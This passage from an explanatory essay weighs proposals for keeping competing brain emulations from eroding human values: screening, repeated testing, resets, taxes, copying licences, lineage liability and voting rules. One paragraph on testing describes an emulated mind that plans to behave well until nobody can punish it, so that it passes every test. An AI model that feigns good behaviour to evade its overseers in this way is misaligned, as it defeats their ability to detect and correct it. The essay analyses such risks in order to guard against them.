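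The research that Hanson quotes also partly supports Bostrom. Many groups of animals have reduced or lost play over time, and the animals that do play tend to have at least enough food. Much animal play is practice for the young, whereas a copy starts work fully trained. Hanson claims only that uploads would play early in their era, and his evidence is good for that period.

Hanson told Horgan in the interview *When Simulations Replace Reality* that uploads would keep mostly the same desires as humans, even those that no longer served a purpose. But he also told Gizmodo that small gains in efficiency would displace more behaviour in an upload economy than they do now. Given enough time, that pressure could remove the desires that had stopped being useful.

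### Is a shrinking share a disaster?

Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He distinguishes two senses in which others might outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of population and wealth shrank.

He calls the second outcome a disaster too, even if nobody robs the survivors. He compares their competitors to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

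This judgement depends on valuing the lost opportunity. Suppose a thousand happy uploads keep their thousand machines for ever, while drudges fill 999,000 new ones. The happy uploads now make up 0.1% of the population, but they have lost nothing they owned. If they would otherwise have filled the new machines with happy copies, 999,000 good lives are missing. Someone who thinks only harm to existing people matters would not count those missing lives as a loss, but could still object on other grounds if the drudges were miserable.

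Caplan takes a more relaxed view in *Good News About Subsistence* (Bet On It). He suggests that parents who worry about falling wages have fewer children and leave them land and capital. Their descendants will make up a shrinking share of the population but need not fall in number. In his 2016 review for Econlib, he calls it bizarre of Hanson to describe humans as "marginalized" when most of them would enjoy a comfortable retirement. Caplan is concerned with how the survivors would fare, while Bostrom also considers who else might have lived.

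Bostrom wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible in total, so a fall in their share would not by itself be a disaster by his standard. He accepts that unfeeling robots which owned property could be a benefit if they made the whole economy grow enough. For example, one per cent of an economy 200 times as large is twice the whole of the original. His fear applies best to resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, because efficient competitors would take them first and leave nothing for anyone else.

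### Could a poor, busy life be a good one?

Much less would be lost if the workers who filled those machines were happy. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, summarises Hanson's case that poor uploads would live in spotless virtual worlds with no hunger and very little crime. Most would be copies of people who love hard work and don't miss leisure.

Past poverty is a discouraging precedent. DeLong's *WEEK 2* (2026) describes life for the great majority between 5000 BC and AD 1500 as nasty, brutish and short, and says that farming made people shorter and sicker. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that surveys of people living in poverty do not support a romantic view of it. However, much of that misery came from hunger and disease. Uploads would escape both, and poor ones would mainly be short of time.

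Bostrom left the question open in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary, he expected selection to favour people who like work, and noted that uploads would avoid present sources of unhappiness such as injury. But he asked whether happiness helps people work harder. If it doesn't, selection would not favour happy people.

Hanson compares readers who reject this future to parents who want to disown a child. He asks them first to find out what their descendants would enjoy and take pride in, and what they would criticise about us. He accepts that some readers might still reject their descendants after that, and doesn't say they would be wrong.

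Alexander is among those who still reject it. He points out that the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day, but people value things besides happiness.

Alexander also expects employers to alter their workers. They could imitate the effect of a stimulant in one part of an upload's brain without affecting the rest, and restore any mind they damaged from a backup. A lawyer whose thoughts drifted to philosophy would get a higher dose. An employer who controlled the reward centre of her brain could make her want nothing except the task in front of her. He isn't sure what it would even mean for such workers to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

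Alexander fears that this would be a stage on the way to an "ascended economy", in which nobody benefits from growth. In his example, a company that makes batteries for a mother's car replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines. Later its customers are trucks that supply other automated companies, and its investors are banks run by software. The economy keeps growing after people no longer have any part in it. In a later essay, *Ascended Economy*, he grants that many readers rightly questioned the idea, and tries to develop it further.

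Hanson thinks Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive, a wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss, and love helps people form and keep relationships. Hanson points out that Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and says there would be demand for many copies of him, much as he is, in an upload economy.

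Copying weakens the argument about breaks, though. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagines an upload who spends a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational coach, then saves her state and runs a fresh copy from it for every big job. A million copies could start work remembering the same month off without any of them taking another, so the lineage would get the benefit of a holiday while spending almost no time on one.

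Another commenter distinguishes workaholics who love their work from those who use it to cope with distress. An employer who measured only output might copy both kinds. Hanson's case is therefore strongest where enjoying the work makes people do it better.

### One large loss or a million small ones

Peter McCluskey replied to both Bostrom and Alexander in "ems evolve", a 2017 post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. People disagree about which feature of human life matters most, so he calls that feature X and asks how uploads might lose it.

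Something people value, call it X, might disappear in one identifiable step. If nobody can observe X, nobody will know it has gone. If people defend X in the abstract but forget it as soon as it is inconvenient, McCluskey concludes that it never mattered much to them. He compares them to people who feared that cameras would steal their souls until they found a use for cameras. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, since people also neglect their health under pressure and regret it later. He worries more about losing something real but hard to measure, such as life satisfaction, which he thinks farming or the industrial revolution may have permanently lowered. Even if most people cared about X, it might still be lost, because a few who didn't care could outbreed them.

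McCluskey finds it harder to deal with X disappearing in a million tiny steps, as in Bostrom's outsourcing story. At each step, an upload gives up one of the million features she cares about and doubles the amount of the others. If she adds up what she has, almost every trade raises her total. Going from ten features, with one unit of each, to nine raises it from ten units to 18, and going from two features to one leaves it unchanged. Only the final trade leaves her with nothing, and McCluskey takes some comfort that even selfish people would refuse it. But adding up treats the features as interchangeable, and few people would give up friends, memory and curiosity for a vastly greater sense of humour.

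Endless work troubles him less, because he thinks people could redesign minds to enjoy it without losing much that he values. He suspects that we dislike work largely because a modern career demands longer planning than we evolved for. Uploads might also save their fun for later, like settlers who put off creating good lives until there is nothing left to claim. That plan would fail if uploads had to keep working to defend themselves, but he guesses this would happen only at a few borders between very different civilisations.

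He thinks workers without X would do little harm as long as their owners fully controlled them. They could do more if they settled other galaxies, because they might fill any fraction of the universe. An upload might send them ahead to hold a galaxy until she could fill it with real copies of herself. If she died first, they could keep everyone else out for ever.

McCluskey doesn't think most of this is urgent. He expects alterations to existing uploads to improve efficiency only slightly, which would give others time to react. A variant with an advantage as small as that of the lawyer who never sings would need about 460 rounds of copying to grow from 1% of the population to half. He makes an exception for anything lost in uploading itself, because uploads would multiply too fast for anyone to wait until they reached 1% before reacting.

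### Would feeling come with any capable mind?

Carlsmith describes the fear that competition would cut consciousness to save money, as it might cut holidays. He replies that any intelligent agent that can examine its own thoughts and build a picture of itself and the world might necessarily be conscious. A civilisation that builds spaceships and outwits its rivals would need agents like that, so even the fiercest competition might leave the universe full of conscious minds. He stresses that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know.

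Carlsmith's suggestion would protect consciousness more among Bostrom's drudges, who are still whole minds, than among his outsourcers. A module can do accounts without modelling itself, so the suggestion would protect consciousness among the outsourcers only if some minds stayed whole or networks of modules came to model themselves.

He is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might come from agents getting what they want, though he finds this harder to believe. He doubts that beauty is just good design, as some people say of a gazelle, because he doesn't find missiles beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it benefits those who cooperate, but that gives nobody a reason to be nice to the weak. When competition selects hard for power, anything that accompanied power in the past but isn't needed for it can disappear.

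Unrestrained competition might at least produce a changing variety of creatures, like an ecosystem, rather than copies of a single winner. Carlsmith suggests that people might judge such a world much as they judge nature, which some see as a mixture of good and bad and others dislike. But he thinks it could be really bad, and expects it would still have wars.

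## Could dangerous variants be kept out from the start?

If a project scanned only kind people, there would be no ruthless lineages at the start for selection to multiply. Writers on uploads have proposed ways to choose such people and to stop their copies from changing afterwards.

### Choosing the first uploads

Shulman suggests that we might do best by shaping the character of early uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He doesn't expect their kindness to survive unlimited competition. He thinks uploads would probably try to form a singleton, partly to escape that competition, but selection would keep changing them until they succeeded. By then, the uploads setting the rules might have values we would find inhuman. If the first uploads were kind, selection would have to change them more to get that far, so whatever order they built should stay closer to what people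 care about now.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) also want to screen potential uploads, especially the first ones. They worry about people with high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed how much harm such people can do in power, and the first uploads might have even more influence over the future. In a footnote, Althaus and Baumann concede that competition could bring malevolence back even if none of the first uploads were malevolent.

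Screening out ruthless applicants would still let in kind people who were eager to copy themselves. A project could hardly turn them away, because it would need volunteers who agreed to be copied. It would have to identify and reject the applicants who were both ruthless and eager.

### How well do present-day tests find ruthless people?

The best-known test is the Psychopathy Checklist, on which an examiner scores someone for 20 traits such as lack of guilt, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo pooled results from ten meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.28 with measures of dangerousness such as reoffending and aggression. The correlation was 0.21 when clinicians rated people and 0.34 when people filled in questionnaires about themselves. The higher figure may be inflated, since some of those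 people also reported their own aggression.

Suppose a project tests a thousand people and picks the one who looks safest. If traits follow a bell curve and the correlation between test scores and actual safety is 0.28, that person will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations safer than the mean, or safer than about 82% of people. A perfect test would on average find someone 3.2 standard deviations safer than the mean.

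*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of violence risk tests in patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. In the nine studies that reported error rates for violent reoffending, the tests flagged between 33% and 80% of the people who reoffended and correctly cleared between 55% and 85% of those who didn't. These figures may overstate the tests' accuracy, because 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

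Suppose that a test for ruthlessness matches the best of those figures on both counts, and that 100,000 people apply to be scanned. Gillespie and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% of the general population are psychopaths, so assume 1,000 of the applicants are ruthless. The test rejects 800 of them and passes 200. It also rejects 14,850 of the 99,000 harmless applicants. The ruthless share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.24% of those who pass, and about 19 in 20 of the people rejected are harmless.

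A real test would probably do worse, because it would have to catch people who hide their ruthlessness. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous and manipulative but control their impulses, so they stay out of prison and never get a diagnosis. According to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, examiners score the checklist's callous and manipulative traits least reliably, and those traits predict reoffending less well than an impulsive, antisocial way of life does. A review of 66 studies, quoted in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, found little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy.

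Examiners also disagree outside the laboratory. In research studies, their agreement is usually between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but in one Belgian sample it was 0.42. In some American trials, prosecution experts gave offenders about 24 points on average, while defence experts gave the same offenders about 18. Researchers then paid 108 experts to score identical files, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. An upload company's examiner might likewise be lenient with a brilliant applicant whose copies would earn the company a fortune.

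Employers' integrity tests have a similar weakness. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* reports that test scores correlated at 0.42 with misconduct that workers admitted to, but at only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records.

Althaus and Baumann would like researchers to develop tests that people can't easily manipulate, perhaps by measuring how the brain responds to others' pain. But researchers would need known examples of ruthless people to develop such a test, and most of the examples they have are people who got caught.

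### How much time would screening buy?

In the earlier example, eager uploads double every month and reluctant ones every two months, so the eager grow from one in a million to half the population in 40 months. If screening removes 99 out of every 100 eager people, they start at one in a hundred million and reach half after 53 months, a delay of only about 13 months.

In general, if screening makes a type *k* times rarer and its numbers grow by a factor of *a* per period while everyone else's grow by *b*, the delay is

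ln *k* / ln(*a*/*b*) periods

Removing 99% of the eager delays them by the same 13 months whether they began as one in a thousand or one in a billion, because the formula doesn't include their starting share. The delay depends on how much faster they grow, so screening gains far more time against a type with a small advantage.

| How much rarer screening makes the type | Delay if it doubles monthly and the rest every two months | Delay if it gains 1% per monthly generation |
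|---|---|---|
| 4 times (the test above) | 4 months | 12 years |
| 100 times | 13 months | 39 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 months | 58 years |

Screening for ruthlessness could help a lot if ruthless lineages grow only slightly faster than kind lineages that are equally eager. It would do little against a ruthless lineage that had found a way to seize other people's hardware and double every month.

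Every project would have to screen its applicants. If a tenth of all scans were unscreened, and screening made the eager a hundred times rarer among the rest, they would be only about nine times rarer overall. The delay would shrink from 13 months to about six.

Even a short delay could decide the outcome if people used it to build institutions. Suppose limits on copying take 45 months to agree and bring into force. Without screening, the eager would be about 86% of the population by then and could probably block the limits or ignore them. With the hundredfold cut from screening, they would be less than 6%.

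Fast uploads could also get more done in those 13 months than people could. Salamon makes a similar point about arms races in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If the leader of a race to build AI had the same lead and uploads running a thousand times faster than humans, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At that speed, 13 months would feel like more than a thousand years, which should be enough time to draft a constitution. However, biological humans would experience only 13 months, so they might have to accept rules they had barely had time to read.

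### Testing an upload again and again

After the scan, a project could test an upload much more thoroughly than anyone can test a job applicant. Salamon points out that testers could restart the same upload before each test, so only the testers would learn from one test to the next. If a dishonest upload revealed its dishonesty in one staged situation out of a hundred, 500 different situations would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it.

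That calculation assumes that each situation is a new chance to catch a dangerous upload. An upload that had decided before the scan to behave well until nobody could punish it would pass all 500, because every fresh copy would remember that decision. The testers might find the plan by inspecting the running software, if they knew what to look for. They would also struggle to stage some of the situations that matter most, such as having a billion loyal copies, in which someone who always returns a lost wallet may behave very differently.

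Failing these tests could be much worse than failing an interview. If the first scans destroy the brain, as Hanson expects, a rejected person would exist only as an upload. The project would have to run a mind it didn't trust, store it indefinitely or erase it. The tests might also put thousands of copies through short lives full of temptation and fear. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out this kind of control.

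### Keeping the copies as they were

If each check of a copy against its source missed one error in a thousand and the checks were independent, three checks together would miss one in a billion. But a perfect copy of a ruthless person would still pass, and the checks couldn't prevent a kind copy from changing once it was running.

Resetting copies to a saved state would limit those later changes. However, workers have to learn, so the saved version would occasionally need updating, and every copy made from it would inherit whatever else had changed. Suppose a project updates its saved worker every month, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each time of missing a harmful change. It would have an even chance of missing at least one within about 58 years. Such a change could then appear in the entire workforce overnight, whereas without resets it would start in a single copy. Resets would also preserve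 bad values as reliably as good ones, and Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use them to keep people's goals fixed.

Bostrom suggests another safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before an upload alters herself, she gives people she trusts the power to undo the change if they think her earlier self wouldn't have approved of it. She could also make a copy of herself to oversee the process, with authority to reverse the change within a set time. This would let her experiment with her own mind without relying on the altered version to notice that something had gone wrong.

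The altered version might not want to change back, and might have made copies of herself. If she doubled her numbers every month and the overseer waited six months to decide, it would have to find 64 of her. A slow change might become obvious only after the deadline. The overseer could also undo a change for the better, for example if a selfish woman became generous in a way her old self would have disliked. And the most reckless uploads might not sign such a pact.

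Archived minds could provide a longer-lasting check. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people could preserve whole human minds and ask them what they thought of later choices. A lineage of copies could wake its original every century and ask whether she still recognised its values as her own. She would need a lot of help to understand the world she woke up in, and the copies who explained it could mislead her.

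### The people turned away

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that screening may be unfair because it judges people by dispositions they can't change, whatever they have done. They reply that employers and schools already select for traits such as intelligence, and that people accept intrusive checks for jobs with access to top-secret information. Choosing the first uploads would matter at least as much as filling those jobs.

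But someone who is refused a top-secret job can find another one, whereas someone who is dying and can't upload may lose the chance of an extremely long life. In the example of 100,000 applicants, 14,850 harmless people could lose that chance if no other project would take them. Gillespie and colleagues agree with other researchers that nobody should make life-or-death decisions based on a single test.

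Screening would be less unfair if it applied only to a few places. A project that wanted thirty originals would turn away nearly everyone anyway, and missing one of thirty places is much less serious than a lifelong ban. Later, a society could let people who failed the test upload but not multiply, which would keep them alive without letting their lineages grow, provided someone could enforce the limit.

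Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could also abuse the tests by falsely labelling their opponents psychopaths. They also worry that a regime might use genetic selection to try to breed out rebelliousness by calling it "antisocial". An upload project could do the same more quickly by scanning only obedient people, whose copies might then do whatever a ruthless owner told them.

### Why Bostrom would not rely on prevention

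Bostrom calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main defence. His most direct reason is that some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could. Prevention would require removing them from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. Screening is a partial answer, since a project can refuse to scan these people, and the refusal doesn't harm them. But it would have to keep refusing them for as long as they lived, and so would every other project in the world.

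Even perfect screening would cover only the people who applied, and their uploads could change later. If a new experience or idea made one upload in a billion eager, its copies would become a majority within about five years at the growth rates in the earlier example.

Combining parts of different minds would also produce new variants, even if every part were an exact copy. With a thousand standard modules on the market, there would be about 166 million ways to combine three of them. Testers could approve each module separately and still miss a dangerous combination. A static society might prevent unexpected variants, but Bostrom considers such a society undesirable in itself.

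He would therefore use prevention only to support other measures, where it takes few resources, is ethical, and the harm is clear. Screening the first few dozen uploads might qualify. His main defence would be to change the conditions under which uploads compete, so that those who keep what we value can also prosper.

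## Could laws and taxes make restraint pay?

Laws and customs already influence who multiplies. A country that pays parents for every child will probably have more large families than one that fines them for a third. Bostrom would use laws and customs to let uploads who keep what we value multiply at least as well as those who give it up. He argues that this need not mean propping up the weak, since who counts as strong depends partly on a society's rules.

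Banning rented modules would be the crudest method. In his story, uploads hire modules because they do many jobs better, so a ban would waste a lot of good work. He would rather tax the practice and subsidise whole minds. Uploads would then rent modules only where they gained most from it, and the government could raise the tax until whole minds were able to compete. It would not have to protect whole minds in every trade. Most mindless or joyless workers would do no harm and many would be useful, so the law would need to restrain only those that threatened to take over everyone else's resources.

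### Why not leave it to the market?

People who want a world with singing and play in it could pay for it themselves. Bostrom notes that governments see no special need to tax investment just to get people to enjoy more of their money now. He gives three reasons why leaving it to individuals might not be enough for uploads.

Singers could dwindle because of theft. Efficient lineages might rob the others in a coup or in many small attacks, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. The victims could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Singers could also dwindle without being robbed, because values drift.

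His third reason is that the survival of such lineages is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a million people each value the lineages' survival at 10, and saving them costs a million. Everyone would gain if each person paid 1. But one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each may keep the money, and the lineages disappear even though everyone would have preferred to save them. A tax avoids this by making everyone contribute.

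### A tax on every copy

A government could try to change how fast lineages grow in several ways.

| Instrument | Whom it restrains | How to get round it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on each copy | Everyone who makes copies | Run copies on hidden machines | Lineages that copy, and clients who pay higher prices |
| Required endowment | Poor or reckless copiers | Lend a copy the money, then take it back | Whoever makes the copy |
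| Copying licences | Anyone who can't get one | Run the existing copies faster | Lineages that copy, and clients |
| Cap or rising charge on a lineage's share | The largest lineages | Use several originals with the same values | Large lineages, including kind ones |
| Lineage liability | Lineages whose members commit crimes | Hide who descends from whom | Innocent copies |

Suppose a copy costs 100, and every upload earns 10 a month more than it needs. One lineage spends its whole surplus on copies, so every ten members add one a month and the lineage grows 10% a month. A generous lineage gives away half its surplus, spends the rest on copies, and grows 5% a month. If the first lineage starts as 1% of the population and the generous one makes up the rest, the first reaches half after about 99 months.

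Hanson advises politicians who feel they must act to tax copies, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. If the tax is 100, a copy costs 200 in total, and the two lineages grow 5% and 2.5% a month. The reinvestors now need about 191 months to reach half the population, but they still get there. With a tax of *T*, the two growth rates are

10/(100 + *T*) and 5/(100 + *T*)

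The first is always twice the second, so no flat tax can reverse the takeover, however high it is.

If only the reinvestors paid the tax, they would grow 5% a month, as fast as the untaxed generous lineage. If the two lineages were equally large and the government gave the revenue to the generous one, the generous lineage could grow 10% a month and outgrow the ruthless one. Bostrom suggests something closer to this, with separate tax codes for the types worth preserving and for the rest. But the government would have to tell the two lineages apart, and a ruthless lineage could qualify as generous by giving half its surplus to a charity that secretly bought copies for it.

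### Charging large lineages more

A government that can't judge character could still count copies and tax larger lineages more. Suppose it taxes each copy sold at 4 for every percentage point of the population that belongs to the buyer's lineage. A lineage with half the population would then pay 200 on top of the price of each copy.

| Reinvestors' share | Reinvestors pay per copy | Generous lineage pays per copy | Reinvestors grow | Generous lineage grows |
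|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 400 | 200 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 460 | 140 | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The reinvestors' share of the population rises until it reaches 75% and falls if it goes above that, so it settles there. A steeper charge of the same kind would lower the share towards two-thirds but no further, because a lineage with twice as much to spend per member can afford twice the charge. A hard cap could keep the share below two-thirds.

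But this charge penalises large lineages whether they are generous or ruthless. If the generous lineage had 99% of the population and the reinvestors arrived with 1%, the generous lineage would grow 1% a month and the reinvestors 9.6%. The early part of the takeover would be faster than it would be without the charge. This would matter less if the generous majority consisted of many small lineages.

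Reinvestors could also escape the charge by being many small lineages. Suppose ten originals are equally determined to reinvest everything, and each has a lineage with 9% of the population. Each lineage pays a charge of 36 and grows 7.4% a month. The generous lineage, with the remaining 10%, pays 40 and grows 3.6%. The reinvestors therefore gain ground, though they would lose it if their 90% of the population were a single lineage. They don't need to conspire or even know one another, as long as they all want to reinvest.

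The government could count lineages with similar values as one, but then it would have to measure values, and tests of character are easy to fool. Ancestry is much easier to check, because two copies of the same person share all their memories up to the moment they split.

### Licences and endowments

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think any society would soon limit how often people could do this, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. It might allocate permits, or require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They argue that if such rules would be fair for humans who could reproduce that quickly, similar rules may be fair for digital minds.

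The effect of copying licences depends on who gets them. Suppose 100 reinvestors and 100 generous uploads compete for ten licences a month. The reinvestors have a total of 1,000 to spend, and the generous uploads have 500. In an auction, the price of a licence would rise to 50, bringing the total cost of a licensed copy to 150, and the reinvestors would get about two-thirds of the licences. They would grow twice as fast as the generous uploads, as they did under the flat tax.

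If each group instead received five licences that it could not sell, both would grow 5% a month. But the reinvestors would have 500 a month left over to spend on speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that running an upload twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human. A lineage that could not add members could therefore still do more and more of the world's work. To prevent this, licences would have to limit computing time instead of the number of copies.

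A required endowment would mainly restrain reckless copiers, who would otherwise leave their debts to other people, but it would also protect the copies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a firm or state that creates a mind may lack a parent's sympathy for it. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives.

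If the endowment is 100 and stays locked away, it slows growth as much as a tax of 100, though the copy still owns the money. If the copy may spend it on making more copies, growth slows less. Either way, a patient, ruthless lineage could save for endowments as easily as a kind one, and rich lineages would find it easiest.

### One copy's crime, everybody's fine

Holding a whole lineage responsible for its members' crimes has an advantage over taxes and caps. It punishes harm instead of growth, so a lineage of a billion honest doctors would face no penalty.

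In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson calls this a workable rule, though perhaps not the best one, and suggests that courts should use fines where possible. Suppose a copy can steal 100 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine must exceed 1,000 for the theft to lose money on average. A copy living at subsistence couldn't pay that much, but 10,000 copies could split the fine and pay a little over 0.1 each. Because they would share the fine, the other copies would have a reason to watch the potential thief.

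It would also penalise innocent copies. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, even though the two may have little in common. Copies that split an hour ago are far more alike than the same woman at 20 and at 60, so they might reasonably share responsibility. But the argument weakens as copies grow apart. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson himself leaned towards treating copies as separate people for most purposes, because he expected them to diverge quickly.

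Hanson thinks lineages could use insurance so that their members don't depend on one another's good behaviour. But insurance that paid every fine and charged everyone the same premium would remove the reason to watch anyone. The rule would still discourage crime if insurers inspected lineages and charged more to those that looked suspicious.

A court can't fine a lineage without knowing which lineage committed the offence. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, raise this problem for AI agents, which have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Uploads could do much the same. A lineage might send out a thief with no identity records or traceable past, and an upload assembled from parts of three minds might belong to three lineages or none.

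The threat of personal punishment would not deter members of a superorganism, because they accept deletion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. If the group valued expansion, for example, a court might confiscate its hardware or withdraw its copying licences.

### Hughes and Hanson on who should pay

When Hanson and Hughes debated uploads by email, they argued at length about Hughes's wish to take from the rich and give to the poor. Hanson kept asking him who the poor would be. Suppose a lineage has a million copies who own 10 each, and a biological woman owns 1,000. Each copy is a hundred times poorer than she is, but the lineage as a whole is 10,000 times richer. She would also run out of money before a copy did if she needed 2,000 a year to live and the copy needed only 10.

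Hughes said he didn't need to settle this before wanting a roughly equal society. Hanson thought everything depended on the details, because a tax on copies that paid out to humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if wealth is counted per copy. A standard welfare system might do the opposite. *Em Redistribution*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that if ordinary humans joined the uploads' system, money would flow from humans to uploads, though the system might adjust for uploads' low living costs.

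The post also gives a reason to doubt that lineages would readily vote for redistribution. The top American tax rate jumped from 15% to 67% in 1917, during the First World War. Once researchers account for war, increases in top tax rates have not correlated with wealth, democracy or the governing party's ideology. How much lineages shared might therefore depend on how often they fought expensive wars. The post acknowledges that this evidence is weak.

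Hughes also proposed labour laws that would limit everyone to 50 hours of work a week and require every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own unpaid interests. Under these laws, the lawyer whose copies sing for one hour in every hundred would no longer lose out to a rival whose copies never stop working, because the rival's copies would have to take time off too.

Hanson answered with an example in which an upload costs $1 a year to run but the law sets a wage of $100. Someone starting a business that needs 10,000 workers would pay them $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. Using copies of himself instead would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. The gain from breaking a wage law grows as the legal wage rises further above the market wage. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages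 more than tenfold.

Hughes replied that people already evade tax and minimum-wage laws, yet nobody concludes that we should abandon them. He thought better monitoring could make enforcement cheap, and that voters should decide how much of it to tolerate. Both men agreed that wage laws would need global enforcement, since employers could otherwise move somewhere the laws didn't apply.

Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether limits on copying would hurt anyone. Hanson thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he counts the copies that a high wage would prevent as a serious loss, though not a decisive one. Hughes said that only existing people have rights, so he thinks limiting the number of copies makes sense if it lets those who exist live better.

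David Brin, a science fiction writer who commented on the debate, suggested another way to favour restraint. Some animals produce many young and lose most of them, while others raise a few carefully. Which approach succeeds depends on the environment. A tax on rapid copying would favour minds that make few copies and look after them, and so might a virtual world as varied and unpredictable as life on land. Brin didn't work out how to build such a world, and employers who found it inefficient could run their workers somewhere simpler.

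### A basic income for anyone who can be copied

A guaranteed income is a popular answer to mass unemployment, but unrestricted copying would ruin it. Suppose a government divides a million a year equally among 10,000 humans who need 50 each to live. Everyone gets 100. Then 100 uploads arrive who need only 10 each, claim the same payment, and double their numbers every month. After about seven months there are 10,000 uploads, and each payment has fallen to 50, barely enough for a human. After about ten months it has fallen to 10, which only uploads can live on.

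Paying people according to how much good the money does them would not save the humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the same sum might keep a human alive for a day or a digital mind for a year. They conclude that a government would have to favour humans over minds with at least an equal claim, or else limit copying. Population growth among biological people would take a very long time to threaten a welfare system, but growth among uploads could threaten one within a year.

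One compromise would be to pay each original a single income that all of that person's copies would share. Making another copy would then bring in no extra income. But a copy whose lineage had abandoned it would be destitute unless it had an endowment.

### One person, one vote

Votes would be even easier to multiply than income, because a copy would need to exist only on election day. A party that lost by 600,000 votes to 400,000 could have won with another 200,001 voters. If an upload costs 10 a year to run, hiring enough hardware to run that many for one day would cost about 5,500, as much as running 550 uploads for a year.

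Bostrom and Shulman therefore say that a society able to mass-produce loyal minds must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate who creates them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making people share their vote with their copies, so each of four copies would have a quarter of a vote. The later paper adds that copies made illegally might have less political power than other minds like them, which would remove much of the reason to make them.

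If all copies of a person shared one vote, lineages couldn't win elections by copying themselves, but most of the population would have hardly any say. If a million people each had one such vote, and one of them had a billion copies, those copies together would have a millionth of the voting power. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objected to giving every copy a full vote, because society would then have to restrict legal copying severely, even though anyone who could afford copies would probably want them. The commenter also doubted that democracy makes sense for minds that differ far more than humans do.

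Another critic, in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, wanted to like Bostrom and Shulman's list but found some of its points too conservative and too human. The critic thought they were adapting the idea of universal human rights to a world where its basic categories would no longer apply. The objection has some force for minds that constantly merge and split, but less for early uploads, who would still think of themselves as people and would probably object to being denied the vote.

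### Why Hanson would rather mix than separate

A large, hard-working population with few votes and heavy taxes might rebel. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares this danger to others that nobody worries about. Our children could refuse to pay for our pensions, and short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Short people don't do this, partly because they have close friends who are tall, and partly because they know that another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next.

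He finds violence more common between groups that live apart. Neighbouring countries go to war, and slaves and ethnic minorities have revolted against rulers from other groups. He therefore wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend, borrow and trade through the same institutions. He advises against banishing them to space or the sea, and thinks it would be especially unwise to treat them as property or tax them unusually heavily.

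These comparisons are suggestive, but living side by side does not always prevent war. Many Bosnians had neighbours, friends and spouses from other ethnic groups before the war of the 1990s. Uploads could also differ from humans far more than tall people differ from short people, since they could double their numbers every month and think a thousand times faster. Suppose an upheaval comes about once every 50 years among humans, and just as often in the subjective time of uploads running at that speed. A biological human would then live through an upload upheaval every 18 days. Bostrom and Shulman conclude from similar reasoning that humans would need far more stable protection than any society has had.

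Hanson's warning also limits what taxes can do. A tax of 10 on a copy that costs 100 would probably provoke nobody, but it would delay the reinvestors' takeover only from 99 months to 108. The tax of 100 would delay it much longer, but it would double the price of having descendants and give the reinvestors much more reason to resent it. Endowments and liability fit his advice better because the same rules could apply to humans who copied themselves.

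A light tax might still be enough to support biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving humanity all the world's resources with giving it 0.01% and leaving the rest to digital minds. They suggest ordinary people might find the second outcome at least 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. If uploads made output a million times larger, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything people produce now. A tax that small could make every biological human rich, but it would hardly affect which uploads multiplied.

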